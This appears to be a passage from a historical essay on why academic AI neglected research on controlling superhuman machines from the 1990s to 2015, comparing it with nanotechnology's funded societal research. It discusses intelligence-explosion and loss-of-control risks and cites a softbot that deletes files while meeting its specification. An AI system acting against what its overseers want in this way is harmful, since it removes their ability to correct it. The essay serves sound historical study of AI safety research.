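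The researchers also had some funding. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged a University of Washington research fund, two grants from the Office of Naval Research and three from the National Science Foundation. They identified the grants only by number, so it is unclear whether any sponsor was paying specifically for safety. Gordon worked in a Navy laboratory.

Very few researchers did this work, though it appeared in respectable venues. Gordon replied four years after the call to arms, and her full journal paper followed two years later. Pynadath and Tambe presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms* at a workshop on intelligent agents in Seattle in August 2001. Two direct replies in seven years is a small response to a paper written explicitly to recruit researchers. A complete search of citations would probably find others, and engineers outside AI had been studying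 software safety since at least the 1980s.

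## Where did such warnings lead to funded research?

Joy warned against nanotechnology and AI in the same article, but only nanotechnology soon received federal money for research on its effects on society. AI researchers waited about fifteen years for a comparable set of grants. Comparing the two fields helps show what AI lacked in 2000, although warnings alone don't explain the funding in either field.

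### Nanotechnology's plans before Joy

Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), had spent several years preparing a national nanotechnology program, as the historian McCray (2005) describes in *Will Small be Beautiful?* In 1997 Roco helped organize a workshop that compared American research with Japan's and Europe's. He then chaired a group drawn from several federal agencies, and in March 1999 he presented a plan costing about $500 million to two White House officials. According to Roco's (2004) timeline, nanotechnology was the only new topic recommended in that autumn's budget review. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative on 21 January 2000, about two months before Joy's article appeared.

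The Foresight Institute's safety rules also began before Joy's article, although they were published after it. *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*, a press release of 14 June 2000, traces them to a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the institute's members had discussed regulation throughout the 1990s, and Drexler had described possible safeguards in his 1986 book.

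A rule in the June 2000 draft required that artificial replicators be unable to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Nobody could build such a replicator, so the rule didn't restrict any existing laboratory. But it gave designers a definite requirement, and Merkle's broadcast architecture was one way to meet it.

Joy's call for relinquishment had no visible effect on the money. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, give these totals for federal nanotechnology funding, in millions of dollars:

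| 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 190 | 255 | 270 | 422 | 697 | 770 | 960 |

Funding grew by an average of about 33 percent a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 37 percent a year from 2000 to 2004. (McCray gives a slightly higher figure for 2001, $465 million.)

McCray found "no direct evidence" that Joy influenced Congress's debate on the initiative in the summer of 2000. Lawmakers worried that several agencies would duplicate each other's work and that NSF couldn't manage so much new money. Semiconductor companies, which expected to reach the limits of existing chips, lobbied for the initiative. Still, one senator mentioned the "hysteria and fear" surrounding genetically modified food, and supporters of nanotechnology could easily imagine their field provoking the same reaction.

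### What did Joy change?

Joy probably affected publicity more than budgets. In *Too Little, Too Late?*, Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) counted mentions of "nanotechnology" in a database of popular print media and found 183 in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 in 2003. They thought Joy's article might have mattered as much as the growth of the research and the launch of the federal initiative. The count can't separate these causes because Clinton's announcement of the initiative and Joy's article came so close together.

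Officials would probably have paid for some research on social consequences without Joy's article. The Human Genome Project had run a program on ethical, legal and social questions for about ten years, and the federal climate program had something similar. Joy himself co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee, which recommended research on the socioeconomic effects of computing in 1999, a year before his article. McCray thinks the article had a more limited effect, encouraging policymakers to stress the need for studies of environmental and social risks.

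NSF held a two-day workshop on the societal implications of nanotechnology in September 2000. John Seely Brown presented the longer reply to Joy there that he and Duguid published the next year. McCray takes this as a sign that the organizers saw Joy's article as a threat. Sarewitz attended, and he and Bennett later called the event "wide-ranging and ill-focused".

The workshop's participants didn't all want the research for the same reason. The introduction to the resulting book presented it as a way to benefit from nanotechnology "sooner, better, and with greater confidence". A later chapter said it would help people make "necessary course corrections". These aims can conflict, because finding a serious danger is a reason to develop the technology more slowly. The workshop had some influence on policy. According to *NSF and the Societal Dimensions of Nano-science and Technology*, a committee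 that later argued for more such research drew heavily on the workshop's results.

### What did the money pay for?

The initiative's first-year plan set aside $28 million, about 6 percent of the total, for workforce training and societal studies combined. Bennett and Sarewitz estimated that NSF committed about $10 million to societal studies over the first four years, in grants of about $30,000 to $1.7 million. The federal government spent about $2.7 billion on nanotechnology in that time, so research on its social implications received less than 0.4 percent of that amount.

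Scholars who studied science and society paid almost no attention to nanotechnology in the 1990s, and Bennett and Sarewitz say they took it up only when federal grants appeared in about 2001. Mody writes in *The larger world of nano* that the field "barely existed before 2003" but later had its own journal and professional society. Program managers decided that the subject deserved study before most of the specialists arrived.

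The specialists mostly studied questions Joy hadn't asked. Some grants covered ethics and risk, but others paid for online databases, methods of public discussion and a history of the scanning probe microscope. Self-replication, his main worry, largely disappeared from mainstream discussion. Roco and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley were hostile to Drexler's ideas, and defenders of the initiative argued that self-copying nanomachines were impossible.

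Bennett and Sarewitz suspected that this argument was too convenient. If such machines could run out of control, there would be a strong case for giving up some research. In their view, scientists found that unthinkable, so they had to declare the machines impossible. Bennett and Sarewitz admitted that they were speculating about motives. Smalley's opinion could also have been both convenient and right, and nobody has since built the kind of machine that Joy feared.

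### Congress asks about self-replication

Congress returned to Joy's fears in 2003, after others had raised them too. Michael Crichton's *Prey*, a novel about nanotechnology getting out of control, had become a bestseller. Greenpeace and the ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified crops, had published reports critical of nanotechnology. Kurzweil had also spoken to Congress, mainly about the benefits.

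The U.S. Congress, in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), required the federal program to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns. It specifically included the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Fisher and Mahajan point out that this was one of Joy's concerns, though that doesn't show that lawmakers took it from him. Congress ordered several kinds of work:

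- a research program to identify societal concerns and publish the results;
- activities on those concerns at every new interdisciplinary nanotechnology center;
- an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center, to study the implications and recommend ways to prevent problems;
- a single National Research Council study of whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, defensive technologies and the development of AI.

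The last item is the closest Congress came to commissioning an answer to Joy. It was a single study by one committee, and the rest of the program continued.

Congress authorized about $3.68 billion for 2005 to 2008, but the money still had to be appropriated each year. NSF's share was about $1.73 billion and the Department of Energy's about $1.46 billion. The Environmental Protection Agency's was under $25 million, or 0.7 percent of the total. Congress set no separate sum for the societal research program, but required an annual account of what agencies spent on societal concerns.

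Much of the official interest in these concerns was commercial. Six days after the president signed the law, Philip Bond of the Department of Commerce said the government had to address legitimate ethical issues early "as a business proposition". Fisher and Mahajan describe a widespread fear that the public would reject nanotechnology as it had rejected genetically modified food. Companies and agencies could fear this even if they thought the danger was imaginary. They also feared losing to other countries. Even Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which had written the safety rules, told a House committee that failing to develop nanotechnology would "amount to unilateral disarmament".

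Nanotechnology therefore had a large new budget, officials who worried about public opinion, and earlier programs to copy. Adding social research cost less than half a percent of that budget. DARPA, which funded AI mostly for military uses, didn't have to sell a new industry to consumers.

### AI researchers consider an intelligence explosion

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired the panel. AAAI asked the panelists to consider how soon AI might succeed, including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence.

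AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, several of whom had worked on related questions in the 1990s. Barbara Grosz had helped write the 1994 report to ARPA. Oren Etzioni had co-written "The First Law of Robotics", Milind Tambe had co-written a response to it, and Diana Spears had published "Asimovian Adaptive Agents" under the name Gordon. The panel included three of the five people who wrote these three papers on preventing harm. Other members, such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, were among the best-known researchers in machine learning and robotics.

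After several months of discussion by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The AI panel divided its work among three subgroups.

The first subgroup considered the pace of AI, public concerns about it and the control of intelligent machines. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They gave hardly any reasons, and the closest was their remark that AI scientists openly called the field's progress somewhat disappointing. Disappointing progress is a fair reason to expect no explosion soon, but it doesn't show that Good's reasoning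 is wrong.

The subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report would have been a good place for that explanation. Three years later, a book about the singularity reprinted it as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, which suggests there was still no fuller version.

Despite their doubts, the panelists agreed that research on better ways to understand and verify what complex computer systems might do would be valuable. Gordon had worked on the same problem. Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion", distinguish different kinds, and study how likely and how risky each would be. Hanson had looked for something like this in 1998 and been disappointed. If somebody had funded that work, AI might have had a clearly stated research problem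 about superhuman machines in 2009.

The other two subgroups stayed closer to existing technology. One recommended research on privacy, on machines that explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and on smooth transitions between automatic and human control. Its members knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI in malicious software. They worried that it would happen, though, and wanted researchers to start on defenses before it did. The other subgroup discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and what happens when machines imitate feelings.

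Horvitz and Selman were careful not to push the comparison with the biologists' 1975 meeting too far. The biologists could already modify genes, and they met soon after a moratorium on some of the work. AI researchers faced nothing so urgent. Horvitz and Selman added that some panelists attributed the urgency to non-experts, who had read Kurzweil or heard about a forthcoming film. By 2009, the field's own society was paying attention to the subject and there was a short list of problems, but no grant program existed, and Horvitz and Selman didn't announce one.

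### What changed by 2015

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the warnings of 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He now saw that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds because they thought progress was speeding up dramatically.

His main explanation was that machines were finally beginning to see and hear. For decades, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would describe the program's surroundings. Weld and Etzioni's planner, for example, needed a complete and correct description of the starting state. Neural networks could now produce part of such a description from images and sound, so many older methods became useful in the real world.

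Selman thought the success of neural networks supported Moravec's view that hardware had been the main obstacle. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He also noted that many AI researchers had abandoned neural networks and that nobody had predicted the advance. If so, the experts' comfort in 2009 was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they had not foreseen the development that would change their minds. Selman pointed to greater commercial interest than the field had ever seen, from companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu.

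In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell, Horvitz and Selman signed it. So did Thomas Dietterich, another member of the 2009 panel, who was by then AAAI's president. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey set out the research problems in a longer document, which AAAI's *AI Magazine* printed later that year. They used four headings:

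- **Verification:** does the system meet its formal specification?
- **Validity:** if it does, can it still behave in ways nobody wants?
- **Security:** can somebody tamper with it?
- **Control:** can people still correct it once it is running?

Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting softbot passes the first test but not the second. Some of the problems were therefore not new, but the document connected them to much more capable machines.

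Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million for this research. In July 2015 it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, some of it from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. The average grant was about $190,000, enough for a small group to work for a year or two. Donors had already supported a few researchers, mostly outside computer science departments, but this was probably the first open competition on the subject for academic AI researchers. The total was close to what NSF had spent on nanotechnology's social implications in four years, but a larger part of it went to technical work on the machines.

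Musk had no more standing as an AI researcher than Joy and could be just as alarming, but he offered researchers money, whereas Joy had asked them to give something up. Respected AI researchers had also put their names to the research problems. A professor could sign the 2015 letter, apply for a grant and continue nearly all of the laboratory's existing work.

Selman thought AI researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that it would be much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition or the systems in self-driving cars. He considered it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on their behavior or as separate programs that monitor them. He described these as "interesting research opportunities", which scientists can accept more easily than relinquishment.

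### The position in 2026

The subject has since become an ordinary part of the field. A later AAAI presidential panel's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025) has separate chapters on ethics and safety and on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

The warnings now also come from some of the people in charge of building AI, whereas in the 1990s the idea of an intelligence explosion had come to the field from Vinge, a novelist. In July 2026, staff at AI laboratories asked for a slower pace of development in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the main developers of modern neural networks, wrote about an intelligence explosion in a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others.

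The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI's development, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Vinge also thought superintelligence was unavoidable, but had much less hope of controlling when it came.

Asking researchers to slow down is a smaller request than asking for relinquishment, because they could still reach the same goal later, whereas Joy wanted them to abandon the most dangerous work. The competitive pressure Vinge described makes both requests hard to meet.

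## Why did no research agenda follow in academic AI?

By 2015 academic AI had stated problems, researchers and grants for work on keeping very capable machines under control. It had almost none of this in the years just after Vinge's talk or Joy's article. There are six plausible explanations:

1. Researchers thought superhuman machines were remote, and had reasonable grounds for thinking so.
2. The field's earlier failed promises made such talk costly to a career.
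3. Vinge and Joy gave AI researchers no problem they could work on.
4. The warnings came from outside the field.
5. No funder offered money for the question.
6. The dot-com boom drew attention elsewhere.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about who would have spoken and what would have changed their minds. Most of the direct testimony comes from 2006 or later, and people's memories may have shifted to fit what happened afterwards. Remarks from the 1990s and 2000 are therefore better evidence about those years, even when they are less explicit.

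### Did superhuman machines seem too far away?

The researchers who did speak about the warnings talked mainly about how hard AI was, and opinion changed when progress sped up. This is what one would expect if researchers had ignored the warnings because the machines seemed remote.

Even Moravec, the best-known optimist in robotics, wrote in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) that the best computer-controlled robots of the time were comparable to the simpler invertebrates. He expected robots that learn like mammals to arrive over the next half century. At Stanford in 2000, Holland said AI lacked a theory of intelligence, and Koza said it lacked computing power. Also in 2000, Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the abilities of a five-year-old.

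Researchers gave similar reasons for years afterwards. In May 2006 Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, spoke at the first Singularity Summit, a public conference. According to Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), by a blogger who attended, Thrun said little about the Singularity. He mostly described Stanley, the driverless car that had won DARPA's desert race the year before, as an example of what AI could then do.

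At the following year's summit, Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, objected that accelerating growth was not a general rule. One of his examples, reported in Reason (2007), was the world economy, which he said had grown by a steady 1.6 percent a year for a century. At that rate output doubles about every 44 years, whereas Vinge's runaway requires the doubling time to keep shrinking. Kurzweil replied that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. An Apple II had cost $2,275 in 1977, and a far more capable iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later. His point is fair for computers, but it doesn't answer Norvig's other example, life expectancy, which had also risen without accelerating.

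Ariel Rabkin, a third-year doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, told Forbes (2009) that human-comparable AI was "really hard" and that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. This is only one student's account, but it is a rare report of what computer scientists talked about among themselves, and it suggests that they were unconcerned rather than privately worried.

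The best evidence for this explanation is that some people changed their minds when the technology improved. Selman recalled that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had done so by about 2014. Hofstadter did so later and more publicly. In 2008 Rough Type's *Hofstadter on AI* quoted him as "very glad" that AI still had a very long way to go, because a world of intelligent machines would be too alien for him. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* points to a June 2023 podcast interview in which he revised his view. He had disliked the prospect of such machines all along, but had changed his estimate of how far away they were.

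The remoteness of superhuman machines explains a lack of urgency better than it explains a complete lack of research. Vinge thought they could arrive as early as 2005, and most of the people at the 1992 workshop expected hardware as powerful as the human brain within forty years. Governments also fund research on unlikely dangers. In 1998 NASA set out to find at least 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer across within ten years. An asteroid that size hits the Earth about once in half a million years, so the chance of an impact in any one century is roughly 1 in 5,000. Few AI researchers could have defended putting the chance of superhuman machines within a century that low.

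### Russell's charge of denial

Russell later doubted that his colleagues had considered the matter calmly. In *Human Compatible*, he wrote that AI researchers had spent decades defending the possibility of human-level AI against philosophers, and that some of them began to call it impossible when the conversation turned to risk. He also collected arguments that he thought people should have regretted as soon as they made them. One was that superhuman AI is harmless because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Kelly had made much the same argument about calculators at Stanford in 2000.

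Russell was writing in 2019, mostly about the arguments of the preceding few years, and he had already taken a side in the dispute. In May 2014 he joined the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in warning that success in AI might be the last big event in human history. For the other side, Siegel's *Countering singularity sensationalism* quotes the roboticist Ken Goldberg. He accepted that there had been surprising advances but wrote that progress was "not nearly as steady as some claim".

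Russell's charge of denial probably fits the 2010s better than the 1990s. Researchers in denial would presumably call human-level AI distant when somebody mentions danger and close when they want money. The 1994 report to ARPA doesn't fit this pattern. It was written for the field's largest funder, yet it said that the full version of a competent project assistant was at least one to two decades away. This modesty may have been partly tactical, since ARPA had already paid for too many broken promises, but the report was cautious even though it had no warning to deny.

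### Would speaking up have hurt a career?

If researchers kept quiet to protect their careers, more of them should have worried in private than in public, and well-established people should have been the first to speak. Minsky and Moravec were well established when they wrote about superhuman machines, as were the AI researchers who signed the 2015 letter.

Richard Wallace, the chatbot's creator, came closest to stating this fear at the time. He wrote to *Wired* in 2000 that people in AI and robotics didn't need publicity that would scare off investors. But he was worried about funding for projects, not about losing a job or a promotion.

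A much clearer statement comes from long after 2000. Business Insider's *Scientists Are Afraid To Talk About The Robot Apocalypse* reports that four prominent experts declined to talk about a robot takeover. A fifth, speaking anonymously, said people in the field feared that discussing it publicly would hurt their credibility. The same person said they also thought the topic had already been explained well enough, which is an ordinary reason to decline an interview.

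Hofstadter had reportedly been expressing his fears in private since at least 2014, yet in the following years he still energetically criticized the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public. He was a famous author and a senior professor, so he had little to fear for his career. He may have been unsure. The Business Insider story calls for caution too, because people can keep a worry to themselves for several reasons.

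It is also hard to name anyone who suffered for speaking about the subject. Moravec kept his position at Carnegie Mellon, *Scientific American* printed his forecasts and Minsky's, and Russell and Norvig's textbook became the standard one even though it raised the question of what would happen if AI succeeded.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, interviewed roboticists and AI researchers for his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* and thought that bold forecasts could help the field. According to Oxford University Press's description of the book, he found that visions like Moravec's and Kurzweil's had influenced the National Science Foundation and helped make robotics and AI research a priority. If that is right, a researcher could sometimes gain from talking about superhuman machines. But Moravec and Kurzweil promised readers immortality, and a funder may well respond differently to a warning of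 extinction. The publisher's description is also meant to sell the book, so it may overstate Geraci's findings. Pargman (2016), whose blog page *Next generation screens* includes notes on the book, found it interesting but felt that it "promised more than it delivered".

Fear for their careers is most plausible as an explanation for the silence of graduate students and junior professors, who had the most to lose and were the least likely to leave a record. For the 1990s, the main argument for this explanation is that the AI winter had made researchers careful, but they may also have had nothing they wanted to say.

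### Did the warnings give researchers anything to do?

NASA could act on asteroids because astronomers knew how to look for them and could estimate how many were left to find. Neither Vinge nor Joy gave AI researchers a comparable task. Vinge thought people could only set the "initial conditions" of the Singularity, and most of the projects he listed suited specialists in interfaces and networks. Joy asked people to stop their research, and they could not apply for grants to do that.

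The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers took the subject seriously but did not identify a research problem to work on. In *What about the Singularity?* (BJK, 2006), he imagined a machine that reaches human-level intelligence and has a great deal of thinking time over a weekend. It might decide to destroy humanity, destroy it by accident while learning something else, or just leave. He wrote that people in 2050 might laugh at the worry, the way people laugh at the Los Alamos scientists who thought the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, "but perhaps not."

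The Los Alamos physicists in Kuipers's comparison could work on their problem because they knew enough about nuclear reactions to estimate how much energy burning air would release and how quickly it would lose that energy. They concluded that the fire would go out. Nobody could do a similar calculation for an intelligence explosion. Moravec had written equations for one, but he had no measurement of the exponent on which the answer depended.

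Hofstadter also complained at the 2006 summit that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The attendee at Science and Reason thought this was his best point, and couldn't see much science in the ideas presented.

The lack of a research problem was probably not the main obstacle, though. Weld and Etzioni supplied one in 1994, and their call to arms drew only two known replies in seven years. Their paper was about ordinary software, which should have made it easier to take up than anything about superhuman machines.

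Researchers also don't usually expect a novelist or an executive to formulate their research problems. Minsky had described the danger of a self-improving program with a careless goal in 1984, and AI researchers were trained to turn that kind of concern into a technical question. The weakness of Vinge's and Joy's proposals therefore explains only why their essays didn't start a line of research, not why AI researchers didn't start one on their own.

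### Were the messengers the problem?

Vinge was a novelist, and Joy built operating systems. If no research agenda followed because they were outsiders, AI researchers should have received the same argument better when a colleague made it, and respectable venues should have turned outsiders away.

Association with religious themes and science fiction probably harmed these ideas. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argues that Moravec's and Kurzweil's books closely follow Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, people escape their failing bodies, receive better ones and live forever, and the dead return. Moravec expected future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them. He first published on uploading minds into machines in 1978, in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*. A skeptical researcher who opened these books to check a forecast about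 computers would have found many other claims to doubt.

Hofstadter seems to have thought that this damaged the subject's credibility. According to Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a second-hand account of his summit talk, he doubted the short timescales and the talk of immortality, but he was also concerned that mainstream science neither took the core ideas seriously nor produced serious arguments against them. The blogger wasn't sure of the year of the talk, though MIRI's *Singularity Summit* places the first summit at Stanford in 2006.

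Other evidence counts against this explanation. Moravec and Minsky were insiders, and no agenda followed from their writing either. AAAI doesn't seem to have been hostile to science fiction, since Geraci quotes the society in 2007 as calling it "a window to the future". In July 2006 the society's fellows, among its most distinguished members, invited Kurzweil to explain why he expected a machine to pass Turing's test within about 25 years. In their notes, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, Chao and Aggarwal (2006) credit Minsky with the point that nobody could yet tell a machine to tie shoelaces. Rodney Brooks gave the keynote at the second Singularity Summit, which Corwin (2007) covers in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*. By then prominent researchers were willing to share a stage with futurists, but they still didn't start a research program.

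An outsider's alarm did not prevent research in 2015 either. Musk had compared AI research to "summoning the demon", according to Fortune's *Forget the naysayers, robots pose no threat to humanity, these experts say* (2015). That comparison is at least as lurid as anything Joy wrote, but AI researchers still applied for Musk's money.

### Would money have been enough?

Funding is one of the three parts of a research agenda, so citing a lack of money partly restates the fact that no agenda followed. It helps explain that fact only if researchers would have done the work had somebody paid them.

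The history of nanotechnology supports this, since scholars of science and society took up the subject only when federal grants appeared. But most of them didn't study self-replication, which was Joy's main worry. Funding can therefore create a research community quickly without that community studying the problem in the original warning.

Researchers could also have done the work without a dedicated grant program. Weld and Etzioni had federal research grants, and a professor with a similar grant could have spent part of it on a paper about more capable machines, which would have cost much less than building a robot.

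The subject attracted some money outside the universities. In 2006 Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) founded the Singularity Summit, which regularly drew more than 800 people. In 2009 Forbes reported on two London hedge-fund managers who had flown in for the weekend because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. This money helped pay for talks and an independent institute, but it didn't come through the agencies and review panels that professors depended on.

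### Was everyone too busy with the Internet?

Joy reportedly blamed the dot-com boom for the industry's weak response to his article. The boom also drew some AI researchers into business. In 1996, two years after their call to arms, Weld and Etzioni co-founded Netbot, which made a comparison-shopping program for the Web.

The dates don't fit this explanation well. Vinge spoke in March 1993, more than two years before Netscape's stock-market debut set off the boom. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked on 10 March 2000, two days before The Washington Post reported Joy's warning, and by October 2002 it had lost more than three-quarters of its value. If the boom had been the main distraction, AI researchers should have responded to Vinge before it began or to Joy once it was over. But AAAI didn't commission its study until 2008. Research on nanotechnology's social effects began just as the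 boom collapsed and continued through the slump.

The Stanford symposium of 1 April 2000 drew an overflow crowd, so people had time to listen. Four days later, Jeff Davis wrote to the Extropians list that he thought the audience forgot Joy's message "the instant he finished speaking" because they preferred to hear about wonderful technology. Other attendees, however, found Joy compelling.

Edge's *Communal Intelligence* reports Brooks's broader explanation second-hand. In his account, an earlier generation had worried about intelligent machines, but people stopped worrying for a while because ordinary computers improved so quickly that no other design seemed worth pursuing. This is more plausible than the dot-com explanation because it covers several decades. But it is a later recollection, and the same improvement in computers alarmed Vinge and Joy.

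### Comparing the cases

The table sets the two warnings beside nanotechnology and the later efforts in AI. The entries are rough judgments.

| Case | Did most experts think the danger was near? | Were there workable problems? | Did respected insiders ask for research? | Was there dedicated money? | Did a research program follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI after Vinge, 1993–1999 | No | A few, about ordinary software | Hardly any | No | No |
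| AI after Joy, 2000–2007 | No | A few, about ordinary software | Hardly any | No | No |
| Nanotechnology, 2000–2004 | No, for self-copying machines | Yes, mostly about other effects | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly on other effects |
| AI after the Asilomar panel, 2009 | No | A short list | Yes | No | No |
| AI in 2015 | More than before | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2009 panel is the most informative case in AI because it removed some of the obstacles to a research agenda and left others. Leading researchers suggested questions about an intelligence explosion, but no grant program followed, so having respected advocates and a list of problems was not enough. The field still lacked money and the belief that the danger might be near.

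Nanotechnology helps to separate the effects of belief and money. Most of its experts thought that self-copying machines were remote or impossible, yet a research program on social effects began because officials had a large budget and feared a public backlash. Funding could therefore lead to research despite experts' disbelief, though mainly on nearer problems. In AI, belief and funding both grew at about the same time, and nobody can tell from five cases how much the grants of 2015 would have achieved in 1995.

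Superhuman machines seemed remote, and on this evidence that was probably the main reason no research agenda followed. This perception would also have discouraged funders from offering money and researchers from looking for workable problems. Researchers' fears for their careers and the status of Vinge and Joy probably contributed somewhat, while the dot-com boom explains very little.

### The case that neglect was sound

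In the 1990s, work on controlling a superhuman machine had to compete for researchers' time with many AI problems on which they could make progress. Better speech recognition would help people within a few years, while work on control might help nobody for decades, and researchers would have had no way to test it. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued along these lines in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but thought this less likely than Kurzweil's admirers supposed, and believed that war, poverty and disease needed attention in any case.

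Researchers in the 1990s would also have been studying the wrong kind of system. They would naturally have started from programs like Weld and Etzioni's planner, whose programmer lists every action and its effects. A large language model has no such list, and its behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody set by hand, so twenty years spent refining rules for planners might have contributed little to controlling it.

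Waiting can also be efficient if most of the research can be done faster and better later. As a hypothetical example, ten researchers working on the problem from 1995 to 2015 would have done 200 person-years of work. A later field of 400 people could do the same amount in six months, with real systems to experiment on and much faster computers.

### The case that neglect was a mistake

The strongest reply is that a small effort would have cost very little. Federal spending on AI research was $274 million in 1988. One percent of that is about $2.7 million a year, enough for 14 grants of the size the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015, ignoring inflation. The other 99 percent could still have funded existing work such as speech recognition and robotics. Somebody who saw even a 1 in 50 chance that dangerous superhuman machines would arrive by 2030 could have justified spending that much.

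Some of the early work would also have remained useful after the technology changed. A planner and a neural network can both pursue exactly the goal they are given and still do something nobody wants. Weld and Etzioni's file-deleting softbot had this fault, and the same problem was still listed as a research problem in 2015. Researchers could have studied how to notice an incomplete goal, or how to keep a machine correctable, without knowing what technology the machine would use.

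The plan to wait depends on recognizing the right moment to start. Selman said that nobody had predicted the advance in neural networks that changed his colleagues' minds. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* similarly argues that critics who ruled such machines out were betting that they knew the limits of human ingenuity. A field also takes time to grow. A doctoral student needs about five years to finish a degree, and six years passed between the Asilomar meeting and the first large set of grants. The 400 people in the invented example could do 200 years of work in six months only if they were already trained.

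The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Almost any researcher in 1995 could reasonably have worked on something else, but it was much less reasonable for nearly all of them to do so. AAAI had roughly 11,000 members in 1992, so if one in a thousand had taken up the question, eleven people would have been working on it. They could have tried to estimate the power in Moravec's equations, or to extend Weld and Etzioni's constraints to harms that nobody had listed in advance. Either project might have failed, but even a failure would have given the 2009 Asilomar panel something more definite to discuss.
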